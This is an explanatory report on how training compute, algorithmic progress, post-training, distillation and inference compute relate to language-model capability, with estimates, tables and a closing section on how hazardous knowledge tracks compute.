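Here z is log₁₀ C, y₀ is the curve's lowest value, and R is how far it rises. The fitting rule penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for lying below a model's score as for lying the same distance above it, which pushes the curve up to the 98th percentile of scores.

At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

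The team then fitted the boundary to open models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This result is limited because it measures how many models crossed the boundary and reveals little about how far above it they scored. A flat boundary that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Accounting for compute therefore makes the boundary more accurate, but much of the apparent stability comes from estimating such a high percentile.

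Base models, which have had no post-training, often scored lower than other base models trained with less compute, whereas the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to that boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. This suggests that compute sets a rough limit on how high post-training can raise a model's scores, at least on tests of knowledge.

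Mathematics is the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the boundary fitted to older ones. In a related analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Using the early boundary to rule out strong mathematical ability in a small model would have been a serious mistake.

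In the same study, three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the differences between models across all six tests, but only one clearly rose with compute. Compute may therefore predict a model's general level better than its particular strengths and weaknesses.

### What makes one model more efficient than another

Chance explains little of the variation in loss. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training with low-precision numbers, three repeated runs of the same recipe differed in loss by less than 0.07% after a trillion tokens. Test scores are less repeatable, at least for small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens varied greatly across eight random seeds. Accuracy still varied substantially when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting parameters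 changed.

**Training data.** Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed experimentally that changing only the data can produce large differences at equal compute. To see whether this also holds for published models, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the design and training data of 92 open models and used this information to predict scores on twelve benchmarks. Many developers had not released their full training data, so the team also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt. They sorted these texts into categories such as web pages, books and code, as further evidence of what the model had been trained on.

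Adding these details to the number of parameters and tokens improved predictions on every benchmark by 3 to 28%. Models did best on language and programming together when code made up 15 to 25% of their training data. Models trained on a larger share of web text tended to give less truthful answers.

These correlations come from models that differ in many ways, so they can't prove that the data caused the differences. Some of the improvements are also modest, which suggests that such broad details leave out much of what matters. For example, a forecaster who knows that 20% of a dataset is code still doesn't know how carefully the developer selected it.

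**Learning from a stronger model.** In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The teacher may have needed far more compute to learn to write the worked answers that the student learns from. DeepSeek tested this on its older V2.5 model by adding answers generated with the help of R1, its reasoning model, to the training data. V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its score on a programming test from 31.1% to 37.4%. Its math answers also became twice as long, so part of the gain came from more inference compute.

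Generating the answers takes very little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek post-trained V3 on 1.5 million examples. A model of V3's size would have used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP to write all of them at 1,500 tokens each, or 1/20,000 of V3's pretraining compute. Nearly all the compute behind the teacher's ability was used to train it, and the student's total usually excludes that compute. Epoch AI asks whether it should be included but doesn't settle the question.

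This omission probably explains why some models in the 809-model study look so efficient. The study's smallest major-developer model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro was NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, listed at 10^21.4 FLOP. NVIDIA made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training what remained to imitate the original, but the listed figure covers only that last step. Microsoft and NVIDIA had the two largest developer effects, and Microsoft also trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models.

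Distillation from R1 can't explain all of DeepSeek-V3's advantage over Llama, because DeepSeek-V3 was already 12.6 points ahead on MATH before post-training began.

**Architecture.** Most small changes to a model's design seem to matter little. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compared 20 published changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models, while holding compute per training step equal to within 0.13%. Most of the reported benefits did not appear in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

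Larger changes can matter more. A mixture-of-experts design let DeepSeek-V3 store what it learned in 671 billion parameters while using only 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model with the same data, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%, while the loss on the Pile hardly changed, from 0.658 to 0.657. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of the 9-point gain may be noise. The MMLU score fell by about a point.

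**Training on test-like tasks.** A developer can raise a model's test score without making the model more capable in general by training it on questions that resemble the test, or on the test itself. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied the second case by training series of small models on data containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test and fitting a scaling law to each series. Models trained on copies of the test could reach a lower loss on it than the scaling law predicted for models trained without it, even with unlimited compute. Further training on fresh text weakened the advantage, so a few copies of a test may matter less in a very long training run.

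Contamination does not seem to explain leading models' recent mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models on MATH-500 and on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. If developers had trained on the AIME problems, models released after the competition should have done better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The comparison could not detect training on similar problems, which would raise scores on both tests and may also teach the model some mathematics.

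## How fast does a given amount of compute come to buy more?

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Most estimates of the saving fall between threefold and twentyfold a year, each with a very wide range of uncertainty. The saving also depends on the size of the training run, so no single yearly rate applies to both small and large models. A compute figure is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the run.

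### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a 2026 method reaches with 10^25 FLOP what a 2025 method reached with 4 × 10^25. The efficiency gain is 4, and

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A developer who spends 10^25 FLOP on the new method therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25, measured against the old one.

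Most estimates of the gain come from comparing models released at different times. The simplest way is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. In the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues did this for narrow bands of capability that contained at least three models. They also measured how much capability rose each year among models with about the same compute.

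Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, gives an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

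The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They let the Chinchilla formula change with time:

L = E + A/(N e^(ut))^a + B/(D e^(vt))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The formula calculates a later model's effective parameters and effective data by multiplying its actual parameters and training tokens by factors that grow at rates u and v, respectively. Because C ≈ 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate u + v. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

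The fit estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The ten best-fitting versions of the formula together gave a similar central estimate but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

This estimate covers pretraining only, and it can't separate better methods from better data. Compute grew as methods improved over those years, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The formula also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally efficient, although the previous section showed that they differ greatly. According to Epoch AI's review, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

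### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates mostly use test scores instead of loss. The fastest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which Aaron Scher used the Intelligence Index, a general capability score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Scher fitted a line for each capability level, and the weighted average of the slopes implied that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 60-fold a year. The median slope gave 16-fold, according to Epoch AI's review, and Scher's overall guess was 20-fold.

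| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss, pretraining only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | capability across many benchmarks, as in the ECI | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same paper, simpler regression | the same | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| The same paper, lines through individual models | the same | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
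| MIRI, overall guess | Intelligence Index | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | one benchmark, MMLU | 2- to 5-fold | |
| Anson Ho's overall guess | all training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and some only show how far the results varied.

Other evidence points to the lower part of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year. It also quotes an estimate of threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Prices depend mainly on the cost of running a model, so the second estimate may be a poor guide to progress in training. In the 809-model comparison by Mertens and colleagues, progress shared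 by all developers had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Progress probably looks faster when measured by test scores than by loss because developers have improved their data most for the skills that benchmarks test, such as mathematics and programming. Those improvements would barely change loss on Wikipedia articles. Distillation may also account for some of the gains, since a student model's listed compute usually excludes its teacher's. But Ho notes that some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast rates.

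A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a millionfold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are broadly similar. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap. Published dataset comparisons only partly support this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the best new one was credited with a factor of 10. Ho's other explanation is that some improvements save more compute as models get larger.

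### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models with and without various improvements. They first undid one improvement at a time in a small transformer, such as its optimiser or its way of encoding word order. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them combined, along with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

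They then compared the two designs at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4.

A gap like this widens whenever two methods follow power laws with different exponents. Let p be the old method's exponent and q the new one's, so that loss above the irreducible level falls as C^−p and C^−q. The compute that the new method needs to match an old run of size C is then proportional to C^(p/q), and

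efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If p is 0.07 and q is 0.09, the gain grows 4.6-fold for every thousandfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Moving from Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes cut it by a factor of 2.6. These gains multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The 2024 study estimated the total at about 22,000. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

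The yearly rate of progress also depends on which method is the reference. Suppose a developer switches to a mixture-of-experts transformer, which needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer at every scale, and then trains larger and larger models without changing the method again. The gain over the ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress is zero, but the gain over an LSTM grows about 63% a year.

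The experiments are good evidence that savings can depend on scale, but the total savings are uncertain. The largest models had about 29 million parameters, and Ho's review notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot. The team also ran no experiments on data and covered no innovations after 2023.

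Because the gains from new methods depend on scale, a small developer may gain much less from them than a rate measured on frontier models suggests. If training runs stopped growing, measured progress would also slow, even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace.

### How companies may measure their own progress

AI companies can measure efficiency more directly than outsiders because they can train models of different sizes with old methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, guesses how they do this and illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. In his example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10^26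 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is therefore 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.

This overstates how much compute the new methods save at the old scale. To measure that saving, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain would be only a factor of 2.5.

Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from comparisons of full-size models. But Davidson expects the bias to be small, because a company that compares its methods every few months uses only slightly more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, measured against a design from before a huge increase in compute.

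A regulator needs to know how much compute the 2026 methods would take to match the 2025 model, and neither calculation gives exactly that. If savings grow with scale, the gain measured this way is slightly below 2.5 in Davidson's example, because the 2025 model is the weakest of those compared.

### How quickly a fixed figure loses its meaning

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years

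compute needed = original compute / r^t

The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

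After three years, the compute requirements implied by the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of about 23,000. At the threefold rate, the requirement falls to roughly a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the 60-fold rate, a single H100 chip running at the speed Meta achieved could finish the training in about two weeks.

That last result is very hard to believe. MIRI's rate describes how quickly later models catch up with a level that others have reached, and the compute needed may fall fastest soon after that level is first reached. Even the 2024 study, with its much slower rate, warned against this kind of extrapolation. None of its 231 models showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and its results gave no strong reason to think extremely small models could match much larger ones. Rates of 3 to 10 seem reasonable for forecasts of a year or so. Over longer periods,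 the uncertainty in the rate soon outweighs any error in the original compute figure.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare look at its training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote on X that "most of the Claude models we released this year" had used less than 10^26 FLOP. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. (Anthropic also favours a lower legal threshold.)

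Outside estimates of training compute for GPT-4.5, from early 2025, all exceed 10^26 FLOP. If they are right, some of the best models of 2026 used less compute than a model released more than a year earlier. That is strong evidence that efficiency has improved, but it doesn't give a rate, because McCandlish published only an upper limit.

McCandlish clarified in a later post, linked in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the limit includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It applies to individual models, so it excludes the many experiments Anthropic ran to find its better methods and the compute that customers use. These can require far more compute. At Meta's speed for Llama 3.1 405B, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts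 the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The word "most" also allows exceptions. Before the disclosure, *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model used about 10^27 FLOP, based on the chips a company could devote to one run for three months. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that Mythos and Fable, another of Anthropic's leading models, could still be above the limit. But Nesov lowered an earlier estimate for the company's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000.

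backslashN called the news really bad for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small to be monitored might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov thought this depended on where the more dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10^26. Both numbers are Nesov's guesses.

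McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. The pace may already have changed. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of this speedup, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress. It is still a reason to be careful with yearly rates estimated from older models.

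## How much do post-training and inference compute add?

Two models with nearly equal pretraining can differ in capability by more than a year of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 points for the yearly rise in the best ECI score, so the 22-point gap represents about 16 months of progress. Much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning, and some comes from longer reasoning when the model answers, which does not add to training compute.

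### Equal loss and unequal capability

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded as part of a dispute over whether companies should agree on limits to loss. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the response, lists these figures:

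| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, not Epoch AI's ECI, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two scales seem close, since Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147. If the scales are interchangeable, a 22-point gain would raise a WeirdML score from 20% to about 59%.

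GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table and scores 10 points above GPT-4o. o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, though its loss is barely lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain at nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI used it to teach its o-series models to reason at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to this stage. We can't tell how much from the scores alone, because o3 also uses more inference compute. OpenAI (2025) reports that while developing o3, it increased both reinforcement learning compute and reasoning during inference by another factor of ten. It also trained o3 to use tools such as web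 search. Together, these changes made o3's score 6.5 points higher than o1's.

Equal loss doesn't prove that two models used equal pretraining compute, because better methods can reach the same loss with less. The loss measurements also have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and adds that the test used little text. The tokenizer problem should matter less when comparing GPT-4o with o3, because both came after the change.

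The same article finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, except for GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This fits Epoch AI's trends, in which models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 ECI points a year. Comparing those models with reasoning models probably overstates the effect of reasoning, since developers had good reason to build reasoning models on their best pretrained models.

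Ivanov tried to separate pretraining from everything else. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base model on text written after its training data ended, and fitted

ECI = constant + b × base-model loss + c × release date

The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). A newer model therefore tended to score higher than an older one with the same base-model loss. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so gains at fixed loss were 52% of that pace (interval 35 to 75%). Measuring loss on web text instead of code barely changed the result.

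Every model in this sample already had reasoning training, so the estimate leaves out the improvement from GPT-4o to o1. The date term also covers anything else that changed over time, including longer answers and tuning to well-known tests. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

The writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did later. Others attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents that help with its research. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

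### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

According to Epoch AI, developers once used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. From about September 2024, new reasoning methods made it worthwhile to use more. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at a small fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and still spending $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the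 original total.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on practice problems, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good problems to train on. Epoch AI thinks that competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, left too little time to do so.

The evidence for this account is indirect, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute of either model and Epoch AI infers the company's motives from its circumstances. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The comparison also covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

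Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Tripling it from there would double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

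It is still unclear whether the forecast held. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, credits major investment in pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Both facts fit the forecast, but better data or methods could lower the loss without a larger run. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) asks for a plot of OpenAI's losses against training FLOP, which would help settle the question.

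### How reinforcement learning scales

Loss in pretraining follows a power law, but reinforcement learning usually aims at a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted their results more reliably than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R is the pass rate, which starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling of A. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

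Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer 1,000 problems that it hadn't trained on, 16 times each, and averaged the results. They generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. (A GPU is a chip of the kind used for AI training.)

Their recipe, ScaleRL, builds on GRPO, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. This may be one reason gains start slowly and later level off, since the model fails most problems at first and solves most of the learnable ones by the end.

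The table shows an invented example with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. Its last column converts each gain into equivalent pretraining compute, using the comparison of 809 models, in which ten times the compute added an average of 0.79 to the log-odds of a score.

| Reinforcement learning compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Increase in pretraining compute with the same effect |
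|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | | |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points | 9-fold |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points | 7-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points | 1.5-fold |

At the start of this example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute helps almost as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but by the end it helps very little. So no fixed rate can convert reinforcement learning FLOPs into pretraining FLOPs.

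The rate also depends on the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match and then surpass an 8-billion-parameter model. The kind of task matters too. Khatri and colleagues tested their models on problems similar to the training problems, so the curves don't show how much the same compute would improve, say, translation or factual knowledge.

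Other researchers use a simpler formula, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this formula with the S-shaped curve and found that both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly. Their forecasts can still differ widely. When fitted to the first three rows of the example, the simpler formula stays within about 2 points of the S-shaped curve over that range, but at a million GPU-hours it predicts 73%, well above the curve's 60% ceiling.

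In that paper, forecasts of mathematics scores and average scores were highly reliable at up to twice the compute used in the fit, but forecasts for coding and planning varied more. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a much larger increase in compute, a factor of 10,000. The public experiments are also small. Khatri and colleagues used a little over 400,000 GPU-hours for their whole study, just over 1% of the chip-hours Meta listed for Llama 3.1 405B.

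### Compute-equivalent gain

The last column of the table is an example of a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and applied it to published techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, which means that many people besides the developer could afford it, including people who wanted to add harmful skills.

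If a benchmark score rises by g points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a technique adds d points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/g)

A technique's compute-equivalent gain depends on the benchmark. In Denain's trends, scores rise about 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. A technique that added 12 points to both scores would therefore have a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on GPQA Diamond but only 5 on MATH Level 5.

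Epoch AI's tenfold compute saving from reasoning methods is a newer estimate of the same quantity. Scores on Anthropic's index suggest that the gain can be larger. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at about ten times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, a tenfold increase raised GPT-4.5's score by 10 points, and o3's 22-point gain would be equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase. This figure is uncertain because it depends on one large model, which may have used its compute inefficiently. It also combines the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools.

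These gains can overlap, as savings from better training methods do. For example, a calculator and longer reasoning can both prevent the same arithmetic mistake.

### Inference compute

A finished model can often do better if its user spends more compute on each task, most simply by letting it write more reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index. The token figures below are rough upper estimates because they assume the model wrote at its measured speed of 45 to 49 tokens per second for the whole time it spent on each task.

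| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task | Tokens per task, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 9,000 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18,000 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 23,000 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 27,000 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 52,000 |

Going from low to medium effort doubles the time and adds 9 points, while going from extra high to maximum also doubles the time but adds only 2. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a median score of 37 for models at similar prices. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's highest and lowest scores is more than twice the gap between its lowest score and that median. All five settings have the same training compute, so even an exact count of training FLOP would not predict the differences between them.

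Larger increases in inference compute can keep raising scores on hard tests. François Chollet of the ARC Prize reported that an early o3 system scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, which cut the error rate roughly in half (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-4o had scored 5%, but reasoning alone doesn't account for the difference, because the o3 system had also trained on the test's public examples.

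Another way to spend inference compute is to make repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the correct answer. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but few people could pick out the one sound business plan among 50.

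The model must also have a real chance of solving each problem. Suppose it has a 10% chance per attempt on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is again 5%, but even thousands of attempts would solve only half the problems.

When no checker exists, the user can sample several answers and take the most common one. OpenAI reports that o3, using a Python interpreter, solved 98.4% of problems in the 2025 AIME mathematics competition on single attempts and 100% with the consensus of eight attempts. Voting works here because the model is usually right. If most attempts made the same mistake, the most common answer would be wrong.

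Developers can also run many copies of a model as a team of agents, with some working on separate parts of a task and others checking the results. The team depends on a harness, the software that gives the agents tools and passes work between them. Developers can improve the harness without changing the model's parameters. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge, post-training as what lets the model access it, and the harness as what lets the model apply it.

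All this computation happens after training, so counts of training compute exclude it, and for a single task it is tiny compared with the training run. If 100 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B each processed a million tokens, they would use about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the model's pretraining compute. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and pretraining takes about 6, so total inference compute would match pretraining compute only after the model had processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, or about 47 trillion.

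In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on advanced AI are largely based on the assumption that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs. Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The recent fall in OpenAI's loss contradicts that prediction, but the laws still have a gap because the owner of a finished model can make it more capable by running it for longer.

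## Do dangerous capabilities follow training compute?

Dangerous capabilities rise with training compute across models of very different sizes, because general capability does too. Among models with similar compute, the developer's choices can matter more. Skill at cyberattacks seems to follow general capability most closely. Developers can make a model more persuasive, or remove hazardous biological knowledge from it, with almost no change in compute. In biology, there is also a wide gap between answering questions about laboratory work and helping a beginner do it.

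### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely hazardous knowledge followed compute in the chat models of the time. It tested hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The answers are meant to be harmless, but a model that knows them is more likely to know the dangerous parts of the subject. For general capability, the paper combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one score. It then ranked the models on each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

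| Subject of the questions | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

(The paper prints these numbers with a minus sign, because it counts ignorance of these subjects as safety.)

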